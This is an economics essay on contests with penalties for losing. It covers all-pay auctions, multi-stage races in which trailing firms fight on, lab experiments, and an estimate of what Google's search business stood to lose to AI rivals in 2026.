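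Spillovers can leave the weaker contestant better off than the stronger one. In the all-pay auctions that Betto and Thomas study, the value of the prize depends on both sides' efforts, and a contestant with higher costs and less to gain sometimes gets the larger payoff. Reducing a weak contestant's costs can also make that contestant worse off. When these effects are strong, each firm's stake and technology are not enough to predict which firm will benefit from the contest.

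### Paying to keep something from a rival

A firm may pay to keep a rival from getting something, as in Gilbert and Newbery's auction. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows how a seller can profit from this. The seller has one item, and each potential buyer is worse off if another buyer gets it. Refusing to take part in the sale doesn't protect a buyer, since another buyer may still get the item.

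Suppose an item would bring either of two buyers 60, and each would lose 100 if the other got it. In an ordinary sale, a buyer would pay up to 160: 60 for using the item and 100 for keeping it from the other. But the seller can make more by keeping the item. It asks each buyer for a little under 100 and warns that the other will get the item if that buyer refuses. Both pay, and the seller collects almost 200.

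In general, the seller does best by not selling when a sale would harm the other buyers by more than the item is worth to the one who gets it. Otherwise it sells, but with three or more buyers it can still charge those that don't get the item. Each of them pays up to the extra harm it would have suffered if its most dangerous rival had bought the item instead.

The paper's title refers to Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared who else might get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 the United States provided $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them. Jehiel and colleagues liken this to the case in which a seller earns more by not selling.

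Buyers would be better off if they all refused to take part, because the seller would then keep the item and collect nothing. But under the seller's rules, if the others refused, any one buyer could get the item for slightly less than it was worth. Taking part is therefore each buyer's best choice whatever the others do. Under other rules of sale, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) found in *Strategic nonparticipation*, some buyers do best to stay away even though they can't escape the harm, for example because their presence might make a dangerous rival bid more aggressively.

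Jehiel and colleagues mention sales of important inputs to competing firms as one application, but they don't discuss AI chips. We can infer that chip suppliers could also charge more when buyers fear a rival getting the chips. If the supply of advanced chips is fixed, every chip one AI developer buys is a chip its rivals can't have. A developer with a large losing penalty might then pay more for chips than it expects to earn by using them, and part of its defensive investment would become the supplier's profit. It might also pay for priority in the queue, or for a promise that a particular rival will have to wait.

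Several features of the chip market would limit this. The model has only one item for sale, while a chip supplier can sell to every developer. If the supplier can expand production, one firm's purchase no longer leaves another without chips. Buyers also have to believe that the supplier will carry out its threats and keep its promises, even though it may later want to sell to the firm it agreed to exclude. A supplier that developed its own AI models would have a further reason to withhold chips, because sales to its competitors would hurt it too. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* extends the analysis to sellers that are harmed by their own sales, and finds that such a seller may threaten to destroy the item.

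The harm a firm suffers from losing may also depend on which rival wins. Boosey and Brown's *Network-Dependent Externalities in Contests* models contests in which each player cares which rival wins if it loses. Losing to some competitors hurts such an incumbent more than losing to others, so a single figure for its losing penalty is at best an average.

### Fear of coming last

In the two-firm formulas, a dollar of penalty has the same effect as a dollar of prize. With more contestants, the effect also depends on how many of them the penalty threatens. *Carrots and Sticks* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2010) studies an organiser who wants to maximise total effort and can reward the best performers or punish the worst. The contestants differ in ability, and each knows only its own.

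If rewards and punishments cost the same, the organiser should punish only the worst performer when most contestants are highly able. Even a strong contestant might then come last, because its opponents are probably strong too. When able contestants are rare, it is usually better to reward only the winner.

If punishments cost the organiser nothing, no one can leave and abilities are spread evenly, punishing the bottom half of the field produces the most effort. Punishing more than half discourages able contestants, because they may be punished even if they work hard. In the paper's formula for ten contestants, punishing everyone except the winner adds only 36% as much effort as punishing the bottom five. If one AI firm took over the market, all the others would be hurt, however well they had done. A penalty like this gives each firm less reason to work than one it could avoid by finishing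 a respectable second.

Moldovanu and colleagues also show that the effect of a punishment depends heavily on whether contestants can stay out. In their example with two contestants and evenly spread abilities, the best punishment is 16% of the reward if either contestant can stay out. Contestants in the bottom 16% of ability then stay out, as they would with an entry fee, and total effort is about 8% higher than with no punishment. If both must compete, the same punishment raises total effort by 16%. The difference grows with the size of the punishment. A punishment as large as the reward doubles total effort if both must compete, but no one competes if contestants can stay out.

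People may also dislike losing apart from any money it costs. In *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, contestants compare their result with what they might have won. A contestant who minds disappointment enough would turn down a 30% chance of a prize even if competing were free. Staying out avoids the disappointment, so a manager who fears it may hesitate to compete even when the company's existing profits are at risk.

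A penalty can change how much risk people take as well as how hard they try. *Gambling in Contests with Regret* (Feng and Hobson, 2018) models a contest in which each player watches its own score rise and fall at random and chooses when to stop, and the highest score wins. Losers face a penalty if they could have won by stopping later. With two players and a penalty equal to the prize, each behaves as if it had two opponents instead of one, aiming for a higher score and more often ending up with a low one. By analogy, an executive who expected blame for abandoning AI too early might prefer riskier projects, even with the same budget.

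### Why firms spend more than they would like

Competing firms can all prefer that everyone spend less, even though none gains by cutting back alone. Suppose two equally capable incumbents compete, and each gains 60 if it wins and loses 140 if it doesn't. The difference gives each firm a stake of 200, so each spends 50 and has an even chance of winning. If both spent 25, each would save 25 and still have an even chance. The table shows how much better off one firm is than if it dropped out.

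| | Rival spends 50 | Rival spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm spends 50 | 50.0 | 83.3 |
| Firm spends 25 | 41.7 | 75.0 |

Both firms would be better off if each spent 25 instead of 50. But whichever of those amounts its rival spends, a firm does better by spending 50, because cutting its own budget to 25 would reduce its chance of winning by enough to outweigh the savings. In equilibrium, each firm expects to lose 90 overall, but neither drops out because it would then lose 140.

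Waste is even greater in an all-pay auction. Two identical firms with stakes of 200 would each spend 100 on average, and neither would end up better off than if it had dropped out. Both could save a great deal by holding back, but either firm could then be certain of winning by spending slightly more than the other.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same problem as a race between AI developers to arrive first, in which only the differences between their arrival dates affect their chances. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. These figures imply that if one of three level developers gains a month, its chance rises from 33.3% to about 35%. That month is worth about 1 with a stake of 60 and about 3.3 with a stake of 200. But if all three pay to arrive a month earlier,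 their chances do not change.

Some of this spending may be worthwhile for society even if the firms would be better off spending less. The formulas count only the firms' gains and losses, but customers may also get better products sooner, and data centres built for the contest can remain useful whoever wins.

One firm could not persuade the other to hold back by promising to do the same. If its rival spends 25, a firm with a stake of 200 does best by spending about 46. Fudenberg and Koh describe the problem as one of coordination when further development is so dangerous that each firm would stop if its rival did. Here, by contrast, restraint would need an agreement that the firms could enforce. A larger losing penalty makes such an agreement more valuable, but also makes breaking it more tempting. Without the penalty of 140, each firm would save 7.5 if both halved their spending, and could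 then gain 2.5 by secretly returning to its old budget. With the penalty, each would save 25 and could gain 8.3 by cheating.

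## Races with several stages: when a firm close to defeat fights on

In the race models described at the start, which have no penalty for losing, a firm close to defeat usually gives up. Gelder (2014) added a penalty in *From Custer to Thermopylae* and found that the laggard makes a last stand. His two players compete in a series of all-pay auctions, and the overall winner takes a prize while the loser suffers the penalty. Players also discount the future, so a loss next period hurts less than the same loss today.

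Gelder found that the leader defends its lead if the laggard threatens it. Races are often close when the penalty for losing is large relative to the prize, and landslides occur when the prize is relatively large. A race with only two or three stages left is enough to show how these results can arise.

### One win from defeat

Suppose the leader needs one more win and the laggard needs two. Winning the race brings W and losing it costs L, both as soon as the race ends. A dollar received next period is worth δ today, where the discount factor δ is at most 1. The following illustration uses standard results for all-pay auctions and is not Gelder's own example.

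If the laggard wins this stage, the firms are level and the next stage decides the race. Each firm then has a stake of W + L. Equal firms in an all-pay auction expect to do no better than by dropping out, so each values being level at −L.

One stage earlier, the laggard gets −L now if it loses the stage. If it wins, it reaches a position worth −L one period later, or −δL today. Its stake in the stage is the difference, (1 − δ)L. The leader gets W if it wins the stage and −δL if it loses, so its stake is W + δL.

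If there is no penalty, the laggard's stake is zero and it gives up, as in the older race models. It also gives up if there is no discounting (δ = 1), because delaying the penalty is then worth nothing.

Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2014) give the formulas for an all-pay auction with unequal stakes in *Keep on Fighting*. If the laggard's stake is v and the leader's is a larger amount V, the laggard wins with probability v/2V. On average, the laggard spends v²/2V and the leader spends v/2. The table applies these formulas to a prize of 100 and a penalty of 200.

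| Discount factor | Laggard's stake | Leader's stake | Laggard's average spending | Leader's average spending | Laggard's chance of winning the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 25 | 50 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 260 | 3.1 | 20 | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 280 | 0.7 | 10 | 3.6% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 290 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Winning the stage only brings the laggard level with the leader, so its chance of winning the whole race is half the figure in the last column. The laggard also rarely fights, which can't be seen from the averages. At a discount factor of 0.95, it spends nothing about 97% of the time and an unpredictable amount of up to 10 the rest of the time.

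The discount factor depends on how long a stage lasts. For a firm that discounts future profits at 10% a year, a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a stage of about six months, and a factor of 0.5 to one of about seven years. AI developers release new models far more often than every seven years, so the relevant rows of the table are the lower ones, in which a firm close to defeat fights back only weakly.

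### Paying for one more period of profit

The laggard's stake has a simple interpretation if the penalty consists of lost profits. Suppose an incumbent earns π each period from its old business and will lose all of it from the moment its rival wins. The penalty is the present value of those profits:

L = π + δπ + δ²π + … = π / (1 − δ).

The laggard's stake, (1 − δ)L, therefore equals π. With a penalty of 200 and a discount factor of 0.95, the threatened profit is 10 per period, and the laggard will never spend more than 10 on the stage. If it wins, it keeps its business for one more period and then enters a level contest with an expected payoff no better than −L. Winning is worth one period's threatened profit because it delays that expected loss by one period.

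The penalty has a much larger effect when the firms are level. In a level final stage with a prize of 100, each firm spends an average of 50 without a penalty and 150 with a penalty of 200. In a race won by the first firm to take two stages, with a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty raises each firm's average spending in the opening stage from about 48 to about 138, because neither wants to fall behind.

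When firms are equally threatened by defeat, the penalty for losing should lead mainly to very heavy spending while they are close together in the race. It adds little to the spending of a firm that is one stage from defeat.

### A leader with room to spare

A laggard that is further behind can have a better chance of winning the next stage. For example, it might need three wins instead of two, while the leader still needs one. With the same prize and penalty and a discount factor of 0.95, the laggard's stake is still 10, because winning would again only delay its defeat. But the leader's stake falls from 290 to 14.5.

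The leader has less at stake because it would still be ahead if it lost. It could then win the next stage by spending 10, the most the laggard would bid, and end up with 90. Waiting a period reduces this to 85.5, only 14.5 less than the 100 it would get by winning now. The leader therefore doesn't defend itself very hard. The laggard wins the stage 34% of the time and spends 3.4 on average, compared with 0.2 when it needed two wins.

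If the laggard wins the stage, one more defeat would leave the two firms level, so the leader's stake rises to 290 and it defends its lead vigorously. A laggard that needs three wins has only about a 0.3% chance of winning the race, even though it often wins the first of those stages.

From the same position, the balance between prize and penalty affects how close the race is. If the prize rises from 100 to 1,000 and the penalty stays at 200, the laggard's chance of winning the stage falls from 34% to 8%. If the penalty rises to 1,000 instead and the prize stays at 100, its chance rises to 48%. Gelder reported the same pattern for close races and landslides.

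If the profit at risk in one period is worth more than the entire prize, the laggard in this position becomes the favourite to win the stage and outspends the leader. Deng and colleagues describe Gelder's result similarly, saying that under a severe penalty, a player who falls behind may drastically outperform the one in front.

### When a laggard would pay more

The limit of one period's threatened profit comes from a race in which both firms have the same prize and the same penalty, a case that Gelder's closed-form solutions also cover. An incumbent may have much more to lose than a start-up rival, and this changes the result considerably.

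Suppose the winner again gains 100, but the incumbent loses 200 if beaten, while the start-up loses only what it spent. In a level final stage, the start-up would spend at most 100. The incumbent can therefore guarantee a win by spending 100, which cancels its gain. This makes being level worth 0 to the incumbent, compared with −200 against a rival that also stood to lose 200.

If the incumbent is one win behind, it would pay up to 200 to draw level, because that would save it from a loss of 200. The start-up would pay no more than 100 to stop it. The incumbent therefore wins the stage 75% of the time despite being behind, and spends an average of 50, against the start-up's 25. It still expects to end up 100 below its starting position.

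This reversal assumes that the incumbent's research is as effective as the start-up's. If each of its dollars is half as effective, it would have to spend 200 to be sure of winning a level final stage, and would end up with −100. At a discount factor of 0.95, it would then pay up to 105 to draw level and would succeed about 26% of the time. If its dollars are a third as effective or less, it can't expect to gain anything from being level, so the most it would pay falls back to 10, one period's threatened profit.

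A trailing incumbent's incentive to keep fighting depends on what it expects to happen after it catches up. If it expects to outspend a less threatened rival once they are level, it has reason to spend many times one period's profit to catch up. If it would still be the weaker competitor, that spending only delays its defeat.

The limit also depends on the higher spender always winning. In the lottery-style contest from the previous section, equal firms don't compete away everything they have at stake. If both firms faced a prize of 100 for winning and a penalty of 200 for losing, being level would be worth −125 to each.

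At a discount factor of 0.95, a laggard one win behind now has a stake of about 81. Of this, 10 comes from delaying the penalty and 71 from the prospect of doing better than −200 in the final stage. The laggard spends 16, more than the profit it stands to lose in one period, and has a 27% chance of drawing level. With no penalty, it would still compete but spend only 4.3.

If AI markets lie between the two kinds of contest, one period's profit is too low a limit on spending by a laggard with a reasonable chance of overtaking the leader. That limit fits best where small differences in quality decide who gets the customers and the leader has as much to lose as the laggard.

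### Reasons to fight on without a losing penalty

A laggard may also keep going because each stage is worth winning for its own sake. In *Multi-battle contests*, Konrad and Kovenock (2009) included a prize for each stage as well as one for the whole race. Clark and colleagues report that these smaller prizes reduce the laggard's discouragement.

Suppose the earlier example had no penalty and no discounting, but every stage paid its winner 10. A laggard one win behind would then spend up to 10, the same limit as when it was protecting 10 of profit per period, and would win the stage about 5% of the time. An AI company that sells each generation of its models may similarly have reason to release the next one even if it doubts it will ever lead.

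In the model of Clark and colleagues, two players compete in a fixed number of contests. Each contest has its own prize, but there is no overall prize, and every win gives a head start in later contests. If each prize is 100 and one past win counts as 20 units of effort, then on average a laggard one win behind spends 48 in the last contest and the leader spends 32. The leader can spend less because of its head start, which the laggard has to overcome. The laggard wins that contest 48% of the time.

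The laggard doesn't always outspend the leader. Early in the series, the leader has more to gain from another win, because a larger head start will help it in every later contest. With the same figures and a lead of one win, the laggard spends more only if at most one further contest remains. Level players fight hardest in the first contest, because it determines who starts to build an advantage.

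This could describe an AI market in which each generation of products brings in revenue and past success helps with the next generation, for example by attracting customers or researchers. A trailing firm in such a market may spend more than the leader just to compete on equal terms, so its higher spending would not show that it had an old business to protect.

Falling behind can also change the kind of research a firm does. In Liu (2023), *Hail Mary Pass*, two competitors pay a running cost to stay in a contest and choose between steady progress and a gamble. Only the leader can make the final breakthrough, which arrives at random. The follower always gambles while it remains in the contest, even if the gamble produces less progress on average than the safe method. Steady progress would leave it behind, and it can quit if the gamble goes badly.

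The follower drops out once the gap reaches a certain size. That size grows with the prize and shrinks as the cost of staying in rises or the gamble becomes less attractive. If no gamble is available, the follower quits even when the leader is only slightly ahead.

The leader usually plays safe if a risky project offers no extra progress on average. If the project offers moderately more progress, the leader gambles too when the follower is close to quitting, because a lucky result would end the competition at once. An unusually risky project can therefore be a follower's attempt to catch up or a leader's attempt to drive its rival out.

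In the basic version of Liu's model, the loser gets nothing, so a follower takes these risks without fearing a penalty. If a firm would suffer a loss whether it quit or was beaten, that loss should work like a larger prize, for the reason given at the start, and the follower would keep gambling even when it was further behind. A threatened AI incumbent might respond by backing several unproven methods instead of spending more on the method its rival already does better.

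A laggard has another reason to continue if the leader is slow to use its advantage. In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu (2025) model a contest in which the winner needs two breakthroughs before a deadline. The leader already has one but tends to procrastinate because it gives too much weight to immediate costs. The chaser has none but works until a cutoff before the deadline. If it has made its first breakthrough by then, it continues to the end; otherwise, it stops.

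The chaser may hold out longer, and never gives up sooner, when the leader can't see its progress. A leader that immediately learns of the chaser's first breakthrough starts work earlier, which reduces the chaser's reward for continuing. Chen and Liu compare the procrastinating leader to Nokia, whose fear of disrupting its main products slowed its response to smartphones.

Deng and colleagues found that making a race very long isn't enough to keep the laggard fighting, even though no early defeat is decisive. In one contest they study, a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a fixed number of victories ahead. As the leader pulls further ahead, the laggard's effort dwindles to nothing, even if the finish is still a long way off. However large the required lead, the players' total effort never exceeds a fixed share of the prize, which is less than 100%.

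Deng and colleagues trace this to contests in which only the number of wins matters, not their order. An early win counts forever, so a leader can keep adding to its advantage. If a player must instead win several times in a row, a single defeat wipes out the leader's progress, and the laggard always has a way back. As the required run gets longer, total effort approaches the full value of the prize. Occasional random resets to the starting point also keep both players interested.

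Each battle in their main model is a lottery-style contest, so the trailing firm's decent chances in the earlier two-stage example would not last through a long race in which the leader kept pulling ahead. For an AI developer, the case for staying in depends on whether a new generation of models builds on the previous one or makes it largely irrelevant. If a new method can put all developers back on roughly equal terms, a company far behind may reasonably stay in, even if it has no existing profits to protect.

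### How people behave when they fall behind

Gelder and Kovenock (2017), in *Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*, tested directly whether players who fall behind make a last stand. Pairs of players fought a series of costly battles, and whoever won the majority won the contest. The winner received a prize in both versions of the contest, but the loser faced a penalty in only one. Theory predicts that a player who falls behind will make a last stand when there is a penalty for losing and surrender when there is none.

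The combined results gave mixed support to these predictions. Gelder and Kovenock found clearer evidence when they followed individual players, most of whom fitted one of several types. Some surrendered when behind and others made a last stand, and how often each happened depended on the importance of the penalty. But the most common behaviour was escalation, in which players raise their effort as the contest goes on. In the working-paper version, Gelder and Kovenock (2016) described its predominance as contrary to the theory.

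Averages can hide such differences. If half the players who fall behind quit and the other half double their effort, average effort stays the same, and falling behind appears to have no effect. A larger penalty may then change how many players quit and how many try harder without changing the average much.

This experiment is the most relevant to the losing penalty because the researchers could change the penalty without changing the rest of the contest. It supports the claim that a penalty makes some people fight on. It also suggests that many people spend more as a contest goes on, for reasons the last-stand model leaves out.

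Players close to defeat may fight on because they don't know what kind of opponent they face. *Escalation in conflict games on beliefs and selection* (2020) analyses a contest between people with different motives, who tend to assume that others resemble themselves and revise this belief as they see how opponents behave. Effort rises in later stages as players learn, and the accompanying experiment found evidence of both the learning and the escalation. It also found self-selection, with a player's type affecting whether they go on to the later stages. The people still competing may therefore be unusually determined, which would make persistence look more typical than it is.

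A newer experiment, Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), shows how far people will chase a leader when losing carries no penalty. Its 94 participants ran 470 two-person races to 16 points. In each round, a player could invest nothing, buy one point for 0.2 units of laboratory money, or buy two points for 0.8. If both invested, each received a bonus point, representing what firms learn from each other's research. The winner received 20 units, and tied players shared them. The loser received nothing and still paid its costs.

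The theory for this race resembles the step model described at the start. Level players should both buy two points, and a player two or more points behind should give up. The table shows what followers actually did.

| Points behind | Bought nothing | Bought one point | Bought two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Followers two points behind chose the highest effort 61% of the time, although the theory predicted they would stop. Leaders two points ahead also tried harder than predicted, buying two points per round instead of one 73% of the time. Followers largely gave up only when the gap was five points or more, investing nothing in 94% of those rounds.

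Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, so persisting from behind seldom led to a win. Effort still broadly matched the theory. It was highest among players who were level, lower among leaders and lowest among followers.

Followers also became less persistent with experience. Each participant ran five long races and five short ones, in an order that varied between sessions. In the sessions that began with the short races, followers' average effort fell from 0.97 points per round in the first half to 0.59 in the second. In the other sessions, it fell from 1.10 to 0.95. Some of the early persistence was probably a mistake that people corrected after seeing how the races ended.

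Kassab and Xie also review earlier experiments with broadly similar results. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races with several awards and no fixed end, and found that people responded less to the costs and rewards than standard theory predicts. A model in which players make errors, but make expensive errors less often, fitted their choices better. In a 2018 experiment, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues found that stronger product-market competition raised research spending by firms that were level with their rivals and reduced it among those that were behind, much like the British evidence on entry.

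Silipo (2005) let players choose whether to invest jointly or compete. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This somewhat supports the earlier point that restraint is hard to maintain without an enforceable agreement, although Silipo's players were racing for a prize and had no existing profits to protect.

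The stakes in these experiments were far smaller than an AI company's. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, the prize was worth five Canadian dollars and two points cost 20 cents, so a participant could chase a leader out of curiosity or irritation and lose very little. A company's directors would have to explain a much larger loss to shareholders. They also have more time to think and can pay analysts to assess whether catching up is realistic.

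However, a company's greater resources don't necessarily make it behave like an experienced player. By the second half of a session, players had seen several complete races and could learn from the results. Most executives will never have been through anything quite like the competition in AI, so the less experienced players may be the better guide to their behaviour. The people in charge of a struggling project may also want to continue it even if shareholders would prefer to stop.

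Gelder and Kovenock's experimental results make it plausible that a penalty for losing would lead some trailing firms to keep competing, but they can't show how many billions of dollars it would add to spending. Estimating that requires knowing how much profit a particular firm stood to lose, and how soon.

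## What Google stood to lose in search

Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was just under half the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet doesn't report search profit separately, but its total operating income was $40.58 billion, including $11.12 billion from cloud computing. Everything else therefore earned about $29.5 billion in three months, or nearly $118 billion a year at that rate. That figure includes YouTube and other businesses, but search brings in more than three-quarters of the advertising revenue.

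A rival could do serious damage by taking a small share of this profit. If Google permanently lost a tenth of the $118 billion and discounted future profits at 10% a year, the loss would be worth about $118 billion today.

### How a rival's AI could reduce search profit

Google earns most of its search revenue when people click on ads. That revenue is roughly

queries × ad clicks per query × price per click.

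Google then pays the partners that send it traffic, such as Apple, and covers its own costs. A rival's AI could reduce any of the three factors. It could also weaken the default placements on phones and in browsers that bring Google many of its queries.

Several small declines can combine into a large loss of profit. In a hypothetical example, a search engine has revenue of 100 and costs of 60, including 20 in payments to partners that rise and fall with revenue. It loses 10% of its queries, and clicks per query and the price per click each fall by 5%. Revenue falls by 19%, but profit falls by 38%, from 40 to 25, because the other costs stay the same.

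Google's total number of queries hasn't fallen. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that queries in the third quarter of 2026 grew at their fastest annual rate in five years. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* that Pichai didn't give the rate. The total can also grow while rivals answer a larger share of people's questions. A conversation in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, may involve several queries where an ordinary search needed one.

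The best-known evidence of queries going to rivals came from Apple. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that searches in Safari, Apple's browser, had fallen the month before for the first time. He attributed the drop to people using AI. Google replied the same day that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both claims could be true, since iPhone owners can also search in Google's own app. Apple also had a reason to stress competition from AI, because it wanted the court to let Google keep paying for its default placement in Safari.

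The evidence on ad clicks is more precise. Alphabet left the figures out of its earnings release but included them in its quarterly filing, which Rijo (2026) examined in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The table shows changes from a year earlier.

| Google's search and other properties | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid clicks | +8% | +11% |
| Average cost per click | +4% | +4% |

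Clicks rose 8% and the price rose 4%, which together account for the roughly 12% growth Google reported in search revenue. The price rose equally fast in both periods, so the slowdown came from clicks, which must have grown by 12% or 13% in the first half of the year.

Query growth sped up while click growth slowed, which suggests Google was getting fewer ad clicks out of its extra queries. Clicks per query may also have fallen, but that depends on how fast queries grew, and Pichai didn't give a rate. If queries grew by 15%, for example, clicks per query fell by about 6%. The count of paid clicks also includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store, so it only approximates clicks on search ads.

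Some advertisers describe a larger change. *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *New York Times* interview with Marshall Evans, who buys search ads for small businesses. Evans complained that AI now takes up much of the results page. Over a year, he had cut one client's monthly spending on search ads from $2,000 to $500, and was putting money into Reddit and the streaming service Tubi instead. This is a single client, and the money didn't go to a rival AI developer.

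*Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reports on a study of more than 1,000 users that found Google sending fewer clicks. But Google earns nothing from clicks on ordinary results, so this affects its search revenue only if people are also clicking on fewer ads.

Google's ad prices show little sign of falling yet. The average price per click can be misleading, though, if the cheapest clicks disappear first. Suppose a search engine sells 50 clicks at $1 and 50 at $3, for an average of $2. If it loses 20 of the cheap ones, the average price rises to $2.25 while revenue falls by 10%. On the partner websites where Google also places ads, the number of ads shown fell by 14% in the third quarter and the price of showing one rose by 14%. A rival that sold ads alongside its own chatbot's answers could put more direct pressure on Google's prices, because advertisers would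 have another way to reach people who are about to buy.

### Default placements and the remedies ruling

Abu-Fadel reports that Alphabet's payments for traffic rose by about 10% to $16.4 billion in the third quarter. These payments equaled a fifth of advertising revenue and included money for websites that carry Google's ads and for companies that make Google their default search engine.

These payments reduce Google's loss when users leave. If someone stops searching in Safari, Google loses the ad revenue but no longer owes Apple a share of it. But if an AI company can offer Apple a credible alternative, Google might have to pay more to remain the default, and its profit would fall even if no one changed search engine.

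The court case in which Cue testified could have ended these placements. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for defaults. On 2 September 2025, he refused both requests but banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

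Competition from AI was central to Mehta's reasoning, and he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He thought AI companies had better finances and technology for competing with Google than any traditional search company had had in many years, but he also found that chatbots had not replaced search engines. To stop Google from repeating its old tactics in the new market, he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to its Gemini chatbot app.

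Under the ruling, Google can still pay to protect its search business but can't shut rivals out, so a phone maker can take Google's money and still promote a competing chatbot. Mehta's account of the market also supports the view that Google faced a real penalty for losing, although he described competitors' potential and didn't estimate how much profit they would take.

### Losing clicks to Google's own AI

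Google loses an ad click when someone reads an AI-written answer at the top of its results and ignores the ads, just as it does when someone asks ChatGPT instead. But Google keeps the first person as a user and can show them an ad beside the answer or on their next search.

The figures for the third quarter of 2026 look more like damage from Google's own answers than damage from rivals. If rivals were causing most of it, queries should be falling or growing more slowly. Google's own answers could reduce the money each query brings in even while queries keep growing.

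Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that AI Mode's lower earnings, currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending had all contributed to the slowdown in search revenue, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). AI Mode earns less from its queries than ordinary search, but Google hasn't disclosed how much less. Schindler added that most AI Mode queries came on top of the searches people were already making. Many were from people at an early stage of deciding what to buy.

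Whether AI Mode earns Google more than the searches it replaces depends on its revenue per query and the exact share of its queries that are new rather than replacements for ordinary searches. Google hasn't published either number. If 60 out of every 100 AI Mode queries are new and 40 replace ordinary searches, AI Mode increases Google's revenue as long as each of its queries earns more than 40% as much as an ordinary search. If only 51 are new, each has to earn more than 49% as much.

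That calculation assumes Google would have kept all 40 of the ordinary searches. If 15 of them would have gone to a rival's chatbot, Google gives up only 25, and AI Mode breaks even at 25% of the usual revenue per query. Google sacrifices less by offering AI answers itself when users are more likely to leave.

AI Mode could still do worse than these figures suggest. It probably costs more to run than ordinary search, and the searches it replaces may be unusually valuable ones, such as comparisons of insurance policies or hotels.

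Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington's Information School, said in Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026) that Google was cannibalising its own product, but "they have to because if they don't, somebody else will". Google was still replacing its own profits, as the replacement effect describes, but holding back would no longer protect them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Google's search profit is 100 before AI search arrives, 85 if Google leads in AI search and 50 if a rival does. Google earns 15 less than before even if it wins, so the payoff from winning, W, is −15. The losing penalty, L, is 50. Google's stake, W + L, is therefore 35, which is the most it would pay to be sure of leading.

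If AI answers earn less than expected, so that leading is worth only 70, the stake falls to 20. Disappointing revenue from AI Mode then makes Google poorer and gives it less reason to defend itself, unless a rival's lead would also do more damage than Google had thought. If Google learns to sell ads in AI Mode and leading becomes worth 95, the stake rises to 45.

Google appears to be trying to close the gap. Abu-Fadel reports that Google is introducing ads that can appear during longer AI Mode conversations in the United States. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries in the same week as the results. Some news sites suggested a retreat after one user reported that the AI Mode button had vanished from his search bar. He still had the button on his other machines, and Rijo found no second sighting and no comment from Google.

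### Three falls in the share price

Alphabet's share price gives another rough measure of what Google could lose. If a piece of news makes defeat more likely, and nothing else changes, the company's value should fall by

increase in the chance of losing × stake.

A $150 billion fall in market value could mean that investors saw a 10-point increase in the chance of losing $1.5 trillion, or a 30-point increase in the chance of losing $500 billion. We can't tell which from the price alone. But if the entire fall came from a greater risk of defeat, investors must have thought Google stood to lose at least $150 billion, because the chance of losing can't increase by more than 100 percentage points.

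The table lists three large falls linked to AI and search.

| Date | Main news | Fall in the shares | Approximate loss of market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Error in the Bard demonstration | 7.7% | $100 billion |
| 7 May 2025 | Cue's testimony on Safari searches | 7.3% | $150 billion |
| 29 October 2026 | Third-quarter results | 12.6% | $482 billion |

Bard was Google's first public answer to ChatGPT. In promotional material, it wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The mistake was minor, but investors may have taken it as a sign that Google was behind. They also had other reasons for concern. The day before Google's shares fell, Microsoft had presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. On the day of the fall, Google held an event in Paris but said little about when people could use its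 own AI search. Technology shares were also down that day.

Cue's testimony is more direct evidence, because he described people searching less in Safari, where Google was the default. But he also said that Apple was considering adding AI search services to Safari, which threatened Google's default placement. Investors also didn't yet know whether Mehta would ban Google's payments to Apple. When he allowed them to continue, Alphabet's shares rose by about 9% the next day. Some of the loss in May may therefore have reflected legal risk that had little to do with AI.

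The October 2026 fall was the largest percentage drop in Alphabet's shares since they began trading in 2004, but it is the least useful for estimating the losing penalty. Marketplace reports that revenue fell short of expectations. Earnings per share were $2.12, while analysts had expected about $3.01, although Xinhua attributes much of the fall in net income to losses on Alphabet's investments in other companies. Capital spending had more than doubled in a year, and free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was negative $9.1 billion.

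Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, links Alphabet's fall to worries about AI spending. Other technology shares also fell, according to The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026). The wider fall is more consistent with general doubts about whether AI will pay off than with a belief that Google was losing users to competitors.

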